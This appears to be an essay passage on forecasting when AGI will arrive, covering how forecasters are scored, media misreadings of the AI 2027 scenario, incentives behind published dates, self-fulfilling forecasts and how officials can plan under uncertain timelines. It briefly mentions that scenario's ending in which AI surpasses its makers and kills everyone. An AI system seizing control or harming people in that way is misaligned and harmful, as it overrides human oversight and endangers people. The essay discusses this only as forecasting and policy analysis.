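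Scores can only separate two forecasters on questions where their predictions differ. Suppose both give a 70% chance that a model will pass some test next year. If it passes, both get a Brier score of 0.09, which gives a reader no reason to trust one over the other on AGI. Now suppose they are asked whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will keep a medium-sized firm's accounts for six months without a person correcting it. One says 50% and the other 5%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by ten to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by nearly two to one, because the second gave that outcome a 95% chance and the first gave it 50%. Rival forecasters would therefore help readers most by looking for questions like this together, before either knows the answer.

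The next large batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030 and will show whether forecasters who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. One question is whether Nick Bostrom, who helped run the 2012 poll on HLMI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one; if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, AGI may well arrive before these questions are resolved.

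## What publishing a date does, and how decisions use it

Governments and companies can't wait until 2030 to learn which forecasters were right, so they already act on dates that nobody has been able to check. An expert deciding whether to publish a date has to consider how people would use it, and what they would use instead if the expert refused.

### A remark off the record

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) being asked at a World Economic Forum meeting when superintelligent AI might arrive. He guessed that it would come within his children's lifetime, and stressed that this was "strictly off the record". The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) quotes his account that the *Daily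 Telegraph* named him in an article less than two hours later, with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

Russell shared his guess openly, and it was not alarming. He also told the NZ Herald that superintelligent machines would arrive in his child's lifetime, which the newspaper took to mean 70 or 80 years, and admitted that he was probably wrong. In *Human Compatible*, he estimates about eighty years and says this is considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate.

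In the book he could also explain the figure. He thinks that superintelligence needs several breakthroughs, which should leave some time to prepare, but that it could come quite suddenly if only one breakthrough were missing. An expert who says a few words about timing at a meeting can't include such an explanation and lets somebody else choose the context. Asking for confidentiality may not prevent this.

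### How people read *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project explained its date at length in writing, but many people misread it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. The group said this was one of many possible futures and planned to award thousands of dollars for the best alternative scenarios. Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group had seen no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

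The year in the title was the forecast's mode, the single most likely year. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the story came out, and Lifland's was 2031. The mode can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later years. "Broad Timelines", a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives an example from Kokotajlo's later forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates beyond 2050.

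One co-author of the scenario has explained that the group kept 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and moving a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. A reader of Ord's essay objected that the public would remember only the year, and that a story set between 2028 and 2030 would have stayed useful for longer. Another reader thought it wise to warn people about a danger that could come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

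In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the group added a note to the top of the story "to prevent misunderstandings". It explained that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 had been their most likely year. The note didn't prevent what happened in January, when the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Other outlets passed the story on:

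- The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, told readers in its headline that the end was coming later.
- The Croatian site tportal, in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, used the subheading "2027 was supposed to be the year", directly above a sentence explaining that 2027 had only been the most likely one.
- The Croatian magazine Bug, in *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, announced that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind.

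Bug's headline was wrong about the event as well as the date. In the story, 2027 is the year when AI surpasses its makers. AI kills everyone in only one of the two endings, and that happens some years later. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, accusing several articles of "substantial errors". Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 that August, but by less than readers would think if they took 2027 for the original forecast.

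In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again in an announcement subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Readers who had learned in January that the danger had receded would have needed to see this correction, but news of a small revision rarely reaches as many people as news that a catastrophe is no longer expected.

The named year also helped the story reach powerful people. According to Antena 3, US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview about the AI arms race with China. The story would probably not have reached such people if its title had described a right-skewed distribution with a median around 2030 instead of naming a year. Gary Marcus called the story a work of fiction, which it was, but it included figures that readers could check.

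Ord thinks that if 2027 ends without AGI, people will dismiss the AI 2027 group and perhaps everyone else who worries about AI, including those who never gave that date. The group can reply that 2027 was only the year it considered most likely when the story came out, but the same explanation didn't prevent January's headlines.

### Who gains from a date

People often dismiss an early date as hype and a late one as complacency. Either charge can be true, because most people who give dates could benefit from both early and late ones, in different ways.

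| Speaker | Possible gain from an early date | Possible gain from a late date |
|---|---|---|
| Company leader | Investors, recruits and meetings with ministers | Less pressure for testing and regulation |
| Sceptic | The attention that a public change of mind attracts | A reputation for good sense, and funding for research on other methods |
| Safety advocate | Urgency, donations and volunteers | Credibility that survives if nothing has happened by 2030 |

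A motive alone therefore shows little about which way a date is biased. How people act when a date hurts their interests is more informative. If someone gives early dates to win money or attention, we would expect her to stop giving them when they threaten her income, and to be very reluctant to replace them with later ones.

Kokotajlo has done neither. In 2021 he wrote an essay about what AI would be like up to 2026, and promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. OpenAI then hired him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he had limited freedom to speculate in public while he worked there, and the sequel never appeared. He left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed that refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. In 2025, months after a story made him famous for an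 early date, he published a later one.

This is good evidence that Kokotajlo believes his dates. It is weaker evidence against hype in general, because he risked the shares for the freedom to criticise OpenAI rather than to defend a particular date, and he has since gained a large audience. It isn't evidence that he is right. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said publicly that he had been wrong to think human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away. He was 75, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have, but few people doubt his sincerity. He was just as sincere when he wrongly predicted that AI would soon outperform radiologists.

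Company leaders rarely suffer for an early date when they announce it, and Demis Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language for its effect. But an early date can hurt them later. Early in 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If that hasn't happened by 2031, his investors and critics will be able to quote him. Benjamin Todd scored recent predictions and found them only slightly too fast over 18 months, which also counts against the idea that leaders' dates are mere advertising. A reader can reasonably move a leader's date somewhat later to allow for the sales pitch, but moving it by decades would require evidence that the leader is wrong, not just a motive to exaggerate.

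Some of the people whose forecasts would be most useful are under pressure to say nothing. An employee who knows how a company's unreleased systems perform may need permission to speak, and the company is more likely to give it if the date she forecasts suits its interests. Readers can't correct for the forecasts that go unpublished as a result.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about a technology can affect the people who build it. The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years.

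The chip industry then began to plan around the prediction. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and designs, which come from different companies and are of little use until all of them are ready. A machine maker that expected the next generation in two years had a reason to finish its work then, because finishing earlier would waste money and finishing later would lose customers. When every supplier reasoned this way, the chips arrived on time. From the 1990s the US industry association wrote the expected pace into official roadmaps, which firms and governments used to plan their research. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as saying that the prediction had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any company that didn't keep to the predicted pace would fall behind.

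They think AGI dates can work in a similar way. An early date can draw money and talent into AI and so bring AGI closer, while a late one can discourage investment. But chipmakers knew what the next generation required, and each supplier knew its own part. Nobody has a list of requirements for AGI, so agreeing on 2030 wouldn't help a company work out which missing idea to deliver by 2029. The extra money and people would help a lot if AGI mainly needs computing power and engineering, but much less if it needs an unknown insight.

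Warning about AGI can also speed up its development. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting people interested in it and by helping DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously. The remark may have been partly a jab at a critic, and it was about years of advocacy, not a published date. It still suggests that people who warn that AGI is possible and dangerous can't control whether others respond to the danger or to the possibility.

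Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2032 if nobody reacts to forecasts, but that governments respond to a published forecast by slowing AI down. Their response lowers the chance by 2.5 points for every 10 points in the forecast. A forecaster who publishes 50% lowers the chance by 12.5 points, to 37.5%, so her forecast is wrong. If she publishes 40%, the chance falls by 10 points, to 40%, and her forecast is right.

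Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that there is always an election forecast that will stay accurate after it is published, provided that voters' reactions change smoothly with the published figure. But to find it, a forecaster has to know how people will react. Nobody knows this for AGI, and one forecast among dozens probably has little effect. A forecaster can at least state whether her date assumes that governments keep their current policies. Otherwise, if a warning leads governments to act and this delays AGI, critics will count the warning as a failed prediction.

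### What people hear when experts say nothing

An expert who worries about all this may keep quiet, but silence has effects too. Suppose a country has 100 AI experts. Ten are confident that AGI will arrive within five years, 30 are confident that it is at least fifty years away, and 60 think it could come at almost any time this century. If the 60 decline to answer because they don't know, journalists will hear only from the two confident groups, which contradict each other, and newspapers won't report the most common view among the experts, which is that the date is very uncertain.

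Scott Alexander recalled on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, that before AI Impacts published its first survey, he had often heard people claim that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050. The survey found a few dozen researchers, all of whom had presented papers at leading conferences, who were 100% sure it would come before then. Alexander thought their certainty was absurd. But after the survey nobody could honestly repeat the claim, even though the results didn't show who was right about when human-level AI would arrive.

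Listeners also tend to treat a distant or missing date as a reason to do nothing. Russell describes sober people who argue that there is nothing to worry about because human-level AI is several decades away. He replies that the right time to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives. He suggests that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, no one would say it was too soon to worry.

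The economist Robin Hanson rejects the comparison in *Russell's Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias. People know what an asteroid is and roughly what it would do. He thinks a warning about superintelligence is more like telling people in the year 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons, when they could have done almost nothing useful. In such cases he would save general resources and wait, because people will know much more a decade before the event.

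Hanson's advice depends on a date even more than Russell's does. Waiting until a decade before AGI arrives works only if people can tell when that decade has begun. According to some forecasts in this year's table, it had already begun when Hanson wrote in 2020. His point about usefulness is also weaker now, because researchers can test and study AI systems instead of guessing how they might work. It still applies to preparations that depend on details nobody knows yet, such as which companies or countries will lead.

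Ord says experts also stay silent because scientists usually wait for strong evidence before they announce a result. He thinks this is the wrong custom here, because policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists. A reader asked him how to describe a probability distribution to friends, after most people had found the reader's own attempt, "between 2030 and 2040", too vague to help. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

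### Choosing between a fast project and a slow one

Vague answers can still be enough to act on. Take a researcher who has to choose between two projects. The fast one is worth 10 if AGI arrives before 2032 and 4 if it doesn't. The slow one takes years to pay off, so it is worth nothing if AGI arrives before 2032, but 12 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of AGI before 2032, the expected values are:

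> fast: 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p
>
> slow: 0p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 12p

They are equal when 18p = 8, which makes p about 44%.

| Chance of AGI before 2032 | Fast project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 44% | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 60% | 7.6 | 4.8 |

If an expert will say only "10 to 30%", the researcher can already choose the slow project, because it is better across the whole range. Another year of work to narrow the estimate to exactly 20% would not change her choice. More precision would help her only if the range included 44%.

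The threshold depends on the values of the projects, which are often as uncertain as the date. If the slow project were worth 6 instead of 12 when AGI comes late, the threshold would fall to 17%. That is inside the range of "10 to 30%", so the range would no longer be enough to choose between the projects. The researcher might then learn more by reconsidering how much the slow project is worth than by reading another forecast.

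She could also divide her time without using a probability. If each project's value is proportional to the time she spends on it, putting two-thirds of her time into the fast project and the rest into the slow one gets her 6.7 whether AGI comes early (two-thirds of 10) or late (two-thirds of 4 plus a third of 12). No other division guarantees as much. But if the chance of early arrival is 20%, spending all her time on the slow project has an expected value of 9.6, so by ignoring the expert's rough range she gives up almost a third of the value she could have expected. Some projects, such as a doctorate, are also worth very little if only two-thirds finished.

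### Planning across a wide distribution

In "Broad Timelines", Ord recommends planning for the whole range of dates and gives two reasons for keeping that range wide. First, well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow range must believe that most equally informed people are wrong. Second, many of those people have wide ranges themselves, including Kokotajlo, whom most readers associate with 2027. Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress is 2038. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

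He divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term to show what a median leaves out. The forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. An official who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. In the other terms, the president, the leading companies and relations with China could all be different.

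Ord warns officials against picking whichever date they like from the credible range. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't ignore the risk just because experts also find "no eruption" credible. Ord also warns officials against waiting for the experts to agree. He thinks that won't happen until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses will be left.

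Ord thinks that governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but that people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting a late one. By 2035, today's leading companies may have collapsed, China may have overtaken the West in chips, and unemployment may have turned the public against AI. Plans that depend on who is in charge today would then be useless, but a new research field or a well-run organisation could have grown for nine years. For example, Ord co-founded the charity Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

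He once thought it was too late to write another book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the book's expected value is still 80% of what it would otherwise be. He deducts more because few people work on AI safety now, so each can achieve more than someone who joins later. Overall, he guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

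A reader who agreed with much of the essay drew the opposite conclusion for most people. He gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. He also thinks that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AGI comes early. In the researcher's example, the reader's 50% is above the threshold and Ord's 20% is below it, so the difference in dates changes the decision. The example already accounts for the reader's view of which work stays useful, since the fast project keeps 40% of its value if AGI is late and the slow one keeps nothing if AGI is early. Someone who thought slow projects would keep more of their value if AGI came early would need a higher probability before switching to the fast one.

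### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues give governments similar advice, drawing on defence planning. Military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for situations that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and work out a response to each. Sarma and colleagues want officials to use AGI forecasts in the same way, and to sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives.

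| Policy | Examples | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Useful whatever the date | Staff who can test AI systems, records of how abilities are growing, forums for international talks | Now |
| Security | Checking systems for dangerous abilities before release | When a system shows the ability, with preparations that assume an early date |
| Research and industry | Training scientists, building computing centres | Continuously |
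| Jobs | Retraining, unemployment insurance | When effects on workers appear, using arrangements that already exist |

This sorting greatly reduces the number of decisions that need a date, but some still do. For example, strict safety rules for the next few years make sense mainly if AGI is near, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues ask officials to say openly which assumption such a policy rests on.

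They also consider the popular argument that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. They accept that being caught unprepared could be disastrous, but point out that early rules also do harm that is easy to overlook. Small companies struggle to comply, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempt because of the rules. The argument would also justify almost any amount of spending if taken far enough.

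Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for policies that should wait. For example, a government would reconsider its plans if AI systems took over more than half of AI research. But the researchers warn against making a response automatic, because AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed. That history could equally support a stricter rule. Officials can easily ignore a trigger that is only a prompt to reconsider, so a government could at least decide beforehand who has to report and by what date.

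A trigger also has to leave enough time to prepare. Suppose a government will start a three-year programme when AI can do software tasks that take a person a month. At the growth rates METR has measured, AI would be able to do year-long tasks within about another 10 to 23 months, before the programme was finished. The ability to do year-long software tasks is not AGI, and growth may slow, but an official who chooses this trigger is assuming, intentionally or not, that AGI will arrive fairly late. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the earliest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

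Large language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the study's text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The text repeats at least one old error, Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, which rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Human authors repeat that finding too. Sarma and colleagues' reliance on these products is more awkward, because they want forecasters to be independent of the AI companies. Readers can check the reasoning behind the planning advice themselves, whoever drafted it, but they should look up the cited studies before relying on them.

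### Whether more dates help anyone act

Holly Elmore thinks that people who worry about AI should spend far less time on dates. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite halt to the development of the most advanced AI until it is safe to continue. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close.
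2. A good response to that risk works across a wide range of arrival dates.
3. So a new estimate of the date should rarely change what anyone does, and a plan that changes with every estimate is too fragile.

She has also seen estimates do harm. Some people drop a project that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one, which is usually worse. They act as if work counts only when they finish it before the median year. That is a mistake even on their own forecasts, because a project does some good in every year before AGI, and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving after the median. Ord's calculation about the book shows the same thing. Elmore suspects that people enjoy discussing dates because it feels like a game, and she finds that the subject frightens newcomers without helping them act.

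One critic replied that narrower estimates would help with several important decisions. He added that most people with the power to act don't yet believe AGI could come within ten years, but that careful measurements have persuaded some, including people in governments. Elmore answered that officials will listen more once the public is worried, and that a precise forecast gives them numbers to quibble about. Neither offered data on what persuades officials.

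Elmore is right about any option that is best at every date. If a third project were worth 11 when AGI comes early and 13 when it comes late, the researcher in the example should choose it without asking for a probability. It is less clear whether a pause is such an option. Its supporters have to keep it in place for as long as the danger lasts, which would be harder for a government that stopped AI development twenty years too soon than for one that stopped it two years too soon. Her first premise also contains an estimate, since "too close" is a claim about time. Her argument is therefore a case against constantly refining a date, but it still requires a rough one.

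### Three paths or a flowchart

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* informs governments without requiring them to accept a date. It describes several paths that AI could plausibly take between now and 2030. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short; it could continue at its present rate; or it could speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. An official can work out what her department would need on each path, and which needs are common to more than one.

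The market analyst whose plausible estimates of carbon fibre demand differed more than a thousandfold went further, and gave his bosses a flowchart instead of a number. A government planning a retraining scheme could draw one for AI:

- While people still have to correct AI often on office tasks that take a week, keep measuring and train a small staff.
- If AI does such tasks reliably but few employers use it, pass the law and set the money aside.
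- If employers begin to replace staff, open the scheme.

A flowchart like this doesn't fail if a particular year passes without AGI, and it gives officials something to do at every stage. It works best when officials can finish each step before AI reaches the next stage. If a law takes four years to pass, the government has to start before it knows which branch will apply, and it needs at least a rough probability for that branch to decide whether starting early is worthwhile.

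An official can leave the three paths unweighted while she decides what to monitor, but not when money is short. If she can afford only one of two programmes, and one would help on the fast path and the other on the slow path, she is in the same position as the researcher with two projects. She has to judge whether the chance of the fast path is above or below her threshold, though she doesn't need to estimate a year. Her choice will imply an answer even if no expert is willing to give her one.
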